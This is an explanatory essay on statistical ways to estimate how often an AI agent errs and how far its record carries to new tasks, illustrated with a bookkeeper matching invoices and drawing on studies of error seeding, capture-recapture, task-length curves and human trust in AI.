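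To find out how often the agent fails without a reviewer, she has to let it work without one. She could have it match 200 invoices in a copy of the books, leave its mistakes uncorrected while it works, and check the results afterward. The checks would cost $800, and the agent's mistakes would put no money at risk. Lijo recommends a stricter version for comparing ways of working, in which an independent auditor examines the finished work without knowing how it was produced. Either way, someone still has to know how many errors the final check misses.

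### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. Programmers did this with deliberate bugs in the 1970s, and airports do it every day. Software projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray pictures of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the projected items. Under European rules, officers at many airports who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

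The projections also give officers more to find and feedback on their performance, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare things. Seeded errors could help the bookkeeper in the same way. But her detection rate would be measured with seeded errors in the pile, and it might fall after her colleague stopped planting them.

Seeded errors can also be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the projected images. The officers judged that 34% of such images looked technically wrong or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. An officer who learns to recognize badly placed images will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

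In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the altered rating was two points off, 41% at three points and 55% at four. If the bookkeeper's detection rate varied over the same range, the bound from her 200 clean results would be between 2.7% and 5.1%, depending on which errors her colleague planted. Seeded errors are best modeled on the agent's own past mistakes, especially those that were found only after she had approved them.

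People who plant errors tend to think of wrong entries rather than missing ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information from the papers. A colleague who only alters matches in the bookkeeper's list won't test whether she notices an invoice the agent left off.

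A small test also leaves a wide margin of error. If she finds eight of ten seeded errors, her true detection rate could be as low as 49% at 95% confidence, and at that rate her 200 clean results would give an upper bound of 3% on the agent's error rate. If she finds 40 of 50, her detection rate could be as low as about 68%, and the bound is 2.2%. Fifty extra checks cost $200 of her time, plus her colleague's time in preparing them. The colleague must keep a list of the seeded errors and remove the ten she missed, or they could cause ten wrong payments.

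Clinical laboratories in the United States have to process samples whose known results are withheld from them until afterward. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues want AI companies to test the staff who oversee their internal agents in a similar way. They found no published test of the people who review what automated monitors flag, although some companies have let outsiders plant faults to test the monitors themselves. They expect such tests of reviewers to overstate everyday performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

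### A second reviewer

A second person who independently checks the same matches will find some of the errors the first missed. The overlap between their findings also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They trap some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch carry marks. If most do, the population must be small.

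Suppose that the bookkeeper and a colleague each check the same 1,000 matches without comparing notes. She finds 12 errors and he finds ten, including eight that she also found. So she caught eight of his ten, which suggests that her detection rate is 80%. Four errors are hers alone and two are his alone. The formula in El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, estimates the number that both missed as

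(found only by her × found only by him) / found by both = 4 × 2 / 8 = 1

The total is therefore about 15 errors, a failure rate of 1.5%. El-Emam and Laitenberger prefer a slightly adjusted version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which is less biased when the numbers are small and gives 14.9 here.

The formula assumes that errors found by one reviewer are no easier than the rest for the other to find, but both tend to find the obvious ones. If there are ten easy errors, each of which either reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and ten hard ones with a 10% chance, each reviewer finds ten errors on average, and 8.2 of these are the same. The formula then estimates that both reviewers missed fewer than one error, when they actually missed about eight.

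Studies of document inspections found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, report that the method underestimates the remaining faults, though a correction based on past experience helped. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favorable to teams of two, but their simulations tested whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document again, and a rough estimate can be enough for that. Because the method tends to underestimate, the bookkeeper can reasonably act on a high estimate but shouldn't be reassured by a low one.

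Checking 1,000 matches a second time adds $4,000. The method also fails if both reviewers find no errors, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Their agreement still has some value, since two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of errors will together catch 96%, but 200 clean results can't show that the reviewers are independent.

An AI reviewer would be cheaper than a colleague, but it may miss the same errors the agent did. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had AI models review 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had produced the work caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's leading model raised this to 56.7%. Reviews from the same model overlapped by 52% in their findings, while reviews from different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. But the mixed pair was not significantly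 better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a more independent one.

### Known answers and later outcomes

The bookkeeper can test the agent without relying on her own judgment by giving it invoices whose correct matches she already knows. If suppliers have confirmed last year's accounts, she can run 200 of last year's invoices through the agent and have a spreadsheet compare the answers. If there are no disagreements, the bound is 1.49%, and she doesn't have to divide it to account for errors she missed. The test also avoids Taneja and Weber's selection problem, because nobody corrects the agent during it. The agent must not have access to last year's completed books, or it could copy the answers.

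The test is only as reliable as the answers it uses. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if people's labels contain mistakes, comparing a system's output with those labels measures agreement with the people rather than correctness. If the bookkeeper approved a double payment last year and nobody noticed, an agent that approves the same payment will pass the test. Last year's invoices may also not include the kinds of cases that cause problems now.

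Later events can reveal errors that every reviewer missed, such as when a supplier complains about an unpaid bill or the bank reverses a transfer. Such evidence is easy to collect, but it arrives late, and the delay depends on the work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, note that errors in software surface quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to assess it and long-range plans have no correct answer to compare with.

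She can treat complaints as another check, with a detection rate that rises over time. Suppose 60% of errors lead to a complaint within a year, but only 10% within a month. If 100 of her 200 matches are a year old and the other 100 are a month old, the absence of complaints provides about as much evidence as 70 perfect checks (100 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.1). The bound is then about 4.2%, compared with 1.49% if she counted all 200 matches as confirmed.

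Complaints also reveal some kinds of errors more often than others. If suppliers never report double payments, complaints won't reveal any, however long she waits.

The bookkeeper could ask suppliers for statements instead of waiting, but she should choose the suppliers at random. If she requests statements only about matches she doubts, she will learn little about the errors she approved with confidence. Doctors have the same problem when they give the definitive test for a disease only to patients who already look ill, as they often do, because they rarely discover whom the first test missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this problem, called verification bias, to 1983. If a statement takes $10 of her time and covers 20 matches, ten statements would cover all 200 for $100, an eighth of what it cost to check the matches. They would expose most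 double payments that she and the agent had both missed, unless the supplier had left the second payment off its own books.

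## When does a record on one kind of task apply to another?

Suppose that suppliers' statements have confirmed all 200 of the bookkeeper's matches, so she no longer has to worry about errors she missed. She now wants the agent to process credit notes, which suppliers issue to reduce an earlier bill, and it has never handled one. In its other work for the firm, the agent made three errors in 50 expense claims and nine in 100 letters and calendar entries. The failure rate she should expect on credit notes depends on how she describes this past work.

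| Past work she counts | Results | Errors | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Bookkeeping (invoices and expense claims) | 250 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Office work (everything) | 350 | 12 | 3.7% |

The estimates start from a uniform prior. If credit notes cost as much to check as invoices, and errors in them are as expensive, the break-even failure rate is again 1.25%. She should then check credit notes unless she bases her estimate on the invoices alone.

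Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, each with its own failure rate, and nothing in the case determines which one to use. A narrower class contains more similar cases but fewer of them. For an ordinary invoice from a supplier with 20 clean matches, the class "invoices from this supplier" gives an expected failure rate of 4.5%. If only three of those invoices were above $1,000, the class "large invoices from this supplier" gives 20%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but that rule doesn't specify how many results are enough to make statistics reliable.

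The bookkeeper can ask how the new work differs from the old. The new work may contain the same types of case in different proportions, it may contain types the agent has never handled, or the right answer to the same case may have changed.

### A different mix of familiar cases

Suppose that 190 of the 200 matches were simple, with one payment for one invoice, and 10 were complex, with part payments or one payment for several invoices. The firm then takes on a large supplier, and half of its future matches will be complex. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering, calls this kind of change data drift.

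She can correct for the new mix by giving each past result a weight, *w*, equal to its type's share of future work divided by its share of the record. A simple match gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a complex match gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The weighted share of errors then estimates the failure rate on the new mix. But ten matches now carry half of the total weight, so the estimate is much less precise. The effective sample size, the number of directly relevant results that the record is worth, is

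(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

where Σ*w* is the sum of all 200 weights and Σ*w*² is the sum of their squares. Here it is 200² / 1,053, or 38. With 38 clean results, the 95% upper bound is 7.6%, compared with 1.49% for the old mix.

Even 38 is a generous estimate, because the formula assumes that complex matches are no more likely to go wrong than simple ones. If the agent fails only on complex matches, only the ten results from complex matches are evidence of how often it fails. Ten results without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of 25.9% on complex matches, or 13% on the new mix. She would get about the same bound from 22 directly relevant results.

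If she checked another 90 simple matches and found no errors, the effective sample size would rise only from 38 to 38.6. Checking 90 complex matches instead would raise it to 262, at the same cost of $360.

She may be able to use a separate failure rate for each type, though. With a uniform prior on each rate, she should expect the agent to fail on 0.5% of simple matches and 8.3% of complex ones. The average on the new mix is 4.4%, so she would check every match if she had to treat them all alike. If she can tell the types apart before checking, she can check only the complex ones, which are half of the total.

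### Cases with no precedent

Weighting can't help with a type of task that the agent has never handled. The type's share of the record is zero, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no results to weight.

Suppose 5% of the new supplier's invoices are in a foreign currency and the record contains only domestic ones. The agent could get every foreign invoice wrong, which would put its failure rate on this supplier's invoices at 5% or more, even after a million clean domestic matches. Once more than one invoice in 80 is of an unfamiliar type, the record alone can't show that the failure rate for the whole batch is below the break-even rate of 1.25%. The bookkeeper can still use the record for the domestic invoices if she checks the foreign ones separately.

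### A different right answer

Suppose a bookkeeper starts keeping the books of a second firm. The first firm applies each payment to the invoice named on it, while the second applies it to the supplier's oldest unpaid invoice. The documents look the same, but some of the right answers are different. Alenezi calls this concept drift, a change in the relation between a case and its correct answer. He uses the term for differences between a model's training data and the cases it meets in use, but it applies equally well to a user's record of an agent's work.

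If the second firm's rule gives a different answer for one payment in five, an agent that keeps matching payments as before will get 20% of the matches wrong. Reweighting the old results can't reveal this, because they contain no errors and any weighted average of them will be zero. She has to judge some new matches by the second firm's rule. She can also tell the agent about the rule, but her record doesn't show how well the agent will follow it.

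A theorem from machine learning brings these conditions together. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Shai Ben-David and colleagues considered a system that learns a rule from one set of cases and applies it to another. They proved that its error rate on the new cases is at most the sum of three quantities:

- its error rate on the old cases
- a measure of how easily rules of the kind it uses could tell the old cases from the new ones
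- the combined error, on both sets, of the best single rule available to it

The bound is useful only if all three terms are small. The bookkeeper can compare the old and new documents without knowing any right answers, but she needs some right answers for the new ones to find out whether one rule suits both sets. Her two firms' documents look identical, but no single matching rule works for both firms.

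The theorem covers systems that sort cases into two classes, and nobody can calculate its terms for an agent that uses tools. A user can learn from it what to look for, but she can't use it to calculate a failure rate. It also gives only an upper limit on error, so an agent may do well on new cases that look very different from the old ones.

### Borrowing results from a related task

The firm is now considering using the agent to prepare sales-tax filings. The invoice results are some evidence of how well it would do, since both tasks involve reading amounts and dates from business documents. But the agent would also have to know which goods are taxable and at what rate, which it didn't need to know to match invoices.

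With a uniform prior, she would expect a failure rate of 50% if she ignored the invoice record, which is too pessimistic, and 0.5% if she counted every invoice as a filing, which is too optimistic. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each result on one task counts as a fraction of a result on another. If each invoice counts as a tenth of a filing, the 200 clean invoices count as 20 clean filings. With the same prior, she should then expect a failure rate of 1/22, or about 4.5%, and she can be 95% sure that the rate is below about 13%.

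Each filing's result counts in full as it comes in. After 60 clean filings, she should expect a failure rate of 1/82, or 1.2%, and the invoices would make little difference to that estimate. But if the first 20 filings contain two errors, the invoice results lower her estimate from 13.6% to 7.1%, and she should then ask whether one tenth was too much weight to give them.

The weight should come from evidence about how much the agent's failure rate varies between tasks. Suppose the firm has long records for a dozen kinds of office task, with failure rates that average 2% and have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A Beta distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* is worth

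*m*(1 − *m*) / *s*² − 1

imaginary results, which here is about 21. However long those records are, they tell her about as much about a thirteenth task as 21 results on the task itself. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, they would be worth about 195.

A fixed discount can give too much weight to a long record on a different kind of task. If a user counts each invoice match as one tenth of a tax filing, 20,000 clean matches would count as 2,000 clean filings, and she would expect a failure rate of 0.05% from an agent that may not know the tax rules. Capping the total credit from other tasks is safer. Most users have records for too few kinds of task to estimate how much failure rates vary between them, so they have to guess or rely on published tests of similar agents. A user who guesses should try several weights and see whether her decision changes.

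### From short tasks to long ones

Users often try an agent on small jobs before giving it large ones. Suppose the agent completes 99% of ten-minute tasks. An eight-hour task is as long as 48 of these. If every ten minutes carries the same 1% risk of failure, and any failure ruins the whole task, the agent will complete about 62% (0.99^48) of eight-hour tasks.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this constant-risk model for data from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it takes a person. Under constant risk, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord found that the model fit the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number.

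The model also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a larger gap, with the 80% length four to six times shorter. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned constant risk in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. In that curve, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

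exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

where *s* sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, and if *k* is below 1, success falls more slowly with length. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6.

With *k* at 0.6, an agent that completes 99% of ten-minute tasks should complete about 90% of eight-hour ones, compared with 62% under constant risk. An agent that completes half of all eight-hour tasks would fail 6.6% of ten-minute tasks, compared with 1.4% under constant risk. Success on long projects is therefore weaker evidence about small jobs than the constant-risk model implies. The curves are little help for very reliable work, because Hamilton's and METR's fit about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 on the task length at which an agent reaches 99% success.

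Ord took the new curve to mean that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry a constant 2% risk every ten minutes. The agent completes 99% of ten-minute tasks, as before, but 69% of eight-hour ones. The success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if every task carried a constant 1% risk, even though the risk never changes during any task.

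Zhao used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. He compared how often an agent succeeds at a task two times in a row with how often it succeeds once at a task that is twice as long. If the risk falls during a task, the second half of a long task should be safer than a fresh start, so the long task should be easier than two short ones. No model clearly showed this pattern. For the five strongest models in METR's earlier data, the long task was harder, which suggests that the risk rises. The newer data are less clear, and the result disappears if only tasks with measured human times are included. It also rests on assumptions that the data can't test, such as that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. Even if the result is right, it could mean either that errors build up or that long tasks are harder for agents per minute of work.

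A user can use the curve to estimate the average success rate on many long tasks without knowing the cause. The cause matters if she is deciding when to check on a single long task, because later checks would be more valuable if the risk of failure rises as the task goes on.

Task length also predicts success better over some ranges than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, the latest from May 2026. Difficulty rose steadily with length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. On tasks like these, a record on five-minute jobs may apply to 25-minute ones, but a record on half-hour jobs is weaker evidence about five-hour ones.

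Outside software, task length may matter much less. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI responses to written tasks from across the US economy, and judged 60% of the responses usable without edits. This share was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, it would have fallen to 0.6%. In about half of the job families, length made no detectable difference.

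Much of the contrast is probably because these were written responses rather than long chains of actions with tools. The workers may also have overlooked more errors in longer responses. But the comparison suggests that a user should consider how much each step depends on earlier ones, as well as how many hours a job would take. If the bookkeeper's agent does a day's worth of work on 500 separate matches, it has done 500 short tasks, and one error leaves the other 499 intact. In a year-end reconciliation of the same length, a wrong opening balance can spoil everything after it.

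### How uneven agents are

An agent's success rate can vary widely even among tasks that people would put in the same class. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested agents on 250 tasks in defensive computer security, with four attempts at each. A statistical model of the results predicts that the top group of agents has a 77% chance of success on a task of median difficulty, but that even the strongest agent will fail more often than not on 66 of the tasks. A user who judged that agent by a few jobs like the median task would greatly overestimate its success on those 66.

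Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in METR's repeated runs. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, a model's runs on a given task should have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. So an agent with a 90% success rate may fail almost every time on the same tenth of its tasks, like the agent that always misread certain suppliers' layouts. Repeated success on one task is therefore weak evidence that the agent will succeed on a different one.

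Uneven performance is easier to manage if the user knows where the failures are. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one with unpredictable failures. Suppose the bookkeeper has an agent that gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong and all other matches right, and that these invoices make up 2% of the total. In 1,000 matches, she can check the 20 foreign ones for $80 and will miss four errors, which cost $1,600, for a total of $1,680. If another agent gets only 1% of matches wrong, but at random, her cheapest option is to check none of them, and the ten errors cost $4,000.

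Prunty and colleagues try to find such weak points by measuring abilities instead of average scores. They used AI models to rate how much each of 19,535 test questions demands of abilities such as reasoning about goals, social understanding or keeping track of objects. They then estimate how much of each ability a system has from the questions it gets right. In the six AI systems they profiled, scores varied more between abilities than between model families. They also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work.

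In some tasks, an agent can make up for a weak ability with a strong one, while in others its weakest ability limits how well it can do. An agent with 200 clean matches has shown that it has every ability those matches required. If a credit note requires another ability, such as finding an invoice from many months ago, the record doesn't show that the agent has it. Users may not think to ask whether it does, because they can take such basic skills for granted in a human colleague.

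The profiles leave out attention and prospective memory (remembering to do something later) because the AI raters couldn't agree on how much a question demanded either. An agent that sets aside a doubtful payment needs prospective memory to come back to it. The suitability scores compare systems but don't estimate how often any of them will fail, and Prunty and colleagues say the scores don't replace a trial on the job.

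### Predicting success from what a task demands

If people could rate a new task's demands and predict from them whether an agent will succeed, they would depend less on choosing the right past tasks to compare it with. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tested this on 15 language models. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question makes, including logical reasoning, knowledge of various fields and how unusual the question is. An AI model rated 16,108 questions on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. For each language model, the researchers trained a simple program to predict from these ratings which questions that model would get right.

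AUROC is the chance that a question the model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictions had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks held out of the training data, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks held out. A more complex predictor that read the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell much more on new benchmarks.

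*New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement of a study in *Nature*, calls the study's predictions accurate, which is fair for familiar tasks but generous for entirely new benchmarks. The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, on answering questions rather than acting as agents. On new benchmarks, the predictions worsened most for the models trained to reason step by step, which are the most similar to today's models.

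*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) reports similar results for programming agents. An AI model rated tasks on features such as how much specialist knowledge they require. Predictions of success based on these ratings scored 0.74 to 0.84 on new tasks from four benchmarks used in training, and 0.70 and 0.74 on two held-out benchmarks. Predictions based only on each agent's or model's past success rate scored 0.66 to 0.73 on the training benchmarks, and 0.57 and 0.64 on the held-out ones. But the ratings drew on each task's correct solution and tests, which a user usually doesn't have in advance. Predictions from the task description alone scored 0.71 to 0.79 on the training benchmarks.

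Even a score of 0.75 can help a reviewer decide what to check. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent fails on 1% of matches, so checking every match costs more than it saves. If the risk scores of right and wrong matches follow bell curves of equal width, the riskiest fifth of matches will contain about 55% of the errors. The failure rate is then 2.7% in that fifth, well above the break-even rate, and below 0.6% in the rest, so she should check only the riskiest fifth.

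The same predictions are much less useful for deciding whether to stop checking altogether, because she then needs to know the failure rate itself, and AUROC measures only whether the predictions put tasks in the right order. On new benchmarks, the success rates that Zhou and colleagues predicted were off by about four percentage points on average, which is more than three times her break-even rate.

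### Signs to check before relying on an old record

Before the bookkeeper lets the agent process credit notes based on its invoice record, she can look for signs that the record doesn't apply. She can start by counting how many of the 200 past cases resemble the new ones in document format, currency, size and number of steps. If her log doesn't contain these details, she should assume that few are similar.

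She can also mix 20 old documents with 20 new ones, remove the dates, and ask a colleague to sort them. If he can do it easily, she should ask how he told them apart. Credit notes have negative amounts, for example, and an agent that ignores the minus sign would pay the supplier when the supplier owes the firm. If he can't tell the documents apart, she still has to check that the same rule determines the right answer for both. Working through five credit notes by hand would show her this, and also whether the task requires information or tools that the agent has never had to use.

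Another easy test is to run the agent twice on the same credit notes. If a note has only one right answer and the two runs disagree, at least one run is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, since METR's agents often failed the same task every time.

Then she should check the first credit notes herself. If the agent gets 10% of them wrong and she catches 80% of errors, 20 checks would cost $80 and have an 81% chance of finding at least one error. Finding none would not be enough reason to stop checking, though. Suppose she counts each of the 200 invoices as a tenth of a credit note and suppliers confirm her results. She would then need 59 clean credit notes to expect a failure rate below 1.25%, compared with 79 if she had no invoice record.

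## Do people extend their trust to the right tasks?

The bookkeeper could compare documents and count errors before deciding how well the agent's record on invoices predicts its work on credit notes. Most people are less careful when they give an agent a new task. They form an impression of what else it can do from the tasks they have seen it do well or badly. If that impression is too favorable on some tasks and too harsh on others, they will check the wrong outputs.

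### What one answer tells people about another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these inferences. Respondents to an online survey estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, and the survey produced 18,972 judgments.

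For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they were fairly consistent. A program trained on the judgments predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for one given only whether the first answer was right.

The trained program also predicts that people revise their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). This difference could be rational. After 200 clean matches, a bookkeeper who started with a uniform prior expects a failure rate of about 0.5%. Another clean match hardly changes that estimate, but a single error roughly doubles it.

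People misplace their trust when a model can do one task but fails at another they expect it to manage. Respondents who saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. The model also kept track of the players' positions in one soccer puzzle but lost track in an almost identical one.

### How a stronger model can do worse

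Vafa and colleagues give a small example of how this can make a better model perform worse in use. Two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who tries the weaker model may see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it makes no mistakes. If she concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

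Whether this leaves her worse off depends on how much an error costs. Suppose she has 100 questions of each kind, and answering one herself takes $10 of her time. With the weaker model, she answers all 200 herself, which costs $2,000. With the stronger model, she answers none herself, but 100 of the answers are wrong. She is better off with the stronger model if an error costs less than $20, and much worse off if it costs $400.

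To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched each model's right and wrong answers. They used the trained program's predictions in place of actual people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest (0.569) for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. For users who required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379), and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, scored highest (0.392).

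The second result is weaker than it sounds. The gap is about one percentage point, estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how doubtful people were about the questions each model got wrong. The score is also an average, which cancels out GPT-4's advantage of making fewer mistakes. People were apparently a little less wary of GPT-4 on the questions it got wrong, but the score doesn't show that they would have lost more by using it.

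The ranking is outdated, since all eight models are several generations old. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) provides only indirect evidence about newer ones. It compared models' estimates of how hard exam questions are with how hard people found them. The correlation was 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, so newer models don't necessarily judge difficulty more like people do. The evidence is indirect because a model can misjudge what students find hard and still fail on the same questions as they do.

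### Projecting human difficulty

Users may expect an agent to struggle with the tasks they find difficult themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. They tested it with 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and was about as likely to fail on an easy one as on a hard one.

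The researchers paid 911 people to predict how well ChatGPT would solve problems of varying difficulty, and 222 others to predict how well a randomly chosen person would. People expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of adults who failed a problem, estimates of ChatGPT's chance of solving it fell by about 3 points, and estimates of a person's chance fell by almost 7. Since ChatGPT's actual success hardly varied with difficulty, people trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

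People also raised their expectations of ChatGPT more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one. For two problems 80 points apart in difficulty, the estimates imply that the change in expectations differs by about 13 points after a success and 6 after a failure.

When a user knows little about a system, the difficulty of a task for people is a useful guide if it predicts the system's failures, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is always a mistake. Human difficulty does predict the failures of programming agents to some extent. In METR's tests, these agents failed more often on tasks that take people longer. Length made much less difference in the written tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, so a programmer has better grounds than an office worker for concentrating her checks on long tasks.

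### All or nothing

Projection can also lead people to use an AI system for everything or for nothing. Suppose a manager can give easy and hard problems either to people or to an AI system, and she assumes that a single ability determines success on both. If the AI does better than people on the hard problems, she concludes that it is more able and gives it the easy ones too. If it does worse, she stops using it altogether. Dreyfuss and Raux show that someone who fully projects human difficulty never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem, even when that would be best.

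The researchers tested a milder version of this prediction on 117 people, who made 60 choices between an AI and a randomly selected person and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems. Half of the participants were given an AI called "Morgan", an assistant with a humanlike logo, and the rest were given a "black box". In the final decision, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of the black-box group, and 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

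Some people would have overused the AI even without projection. Someone who tried the AI on half of the 30 easy problems and people on the other half would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing the AI do better by luck. The difference between the groups is better evidence of projection, although in an earlier sample of 309 people the black-box description reduced overuse without making the best choice more common. Overuse also had only a small effect on the number of problems solved. Of the 20 problems in the final decision, using the AI for everything would solve 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for not using the AI.

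### Strange errors and plausible ones

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website for parents. The chatbot chooses from answers people have approved in advance, so when it fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. For about half of the parents, the useless answers were understandable mistakes, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The rest saw stranger mistakes, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. A separate group of parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

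Afterward, 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange mistakes. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second actually used the chatbot, but those are only about 15 and six people.

This reaction may be backward for someone who reviews an agent's work. A reviewer notices immediately that baby food has nothing to do with car seats, so she loses a minute to the error. She can miss a wrong detail in an answer on the right subject, as participants missed most of the hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. If she checks more after strange errors and less after plausible ones, she is responding to how foolish the agent looks rather than to how much harm its errors are likely to do.

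A later experiment found less sign of projection in what people were willing to pay. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

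Errors on simple diagrams did reduce people's general expectations of AI slightly more. The average bid can also hide a change in which tasks people trust the tool with. Someone who has learned that it fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave her average unchanged. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. The pattern in their experiment was easy to learn because all the errors fell at one end of the range, but an agent's failures are rarely that regular.

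### Carrying trust from one task to the next

People also carry their opinion of an agent from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, with the three tasks in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each time, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

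If a participant's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. Part of this link could come from people who are optimistic about AI in general and give high estimates throughout. But the order of tasks was random, so general optimism can't explain why the assistant's accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the researchers left the participant's own previous estimate out of the analysis.

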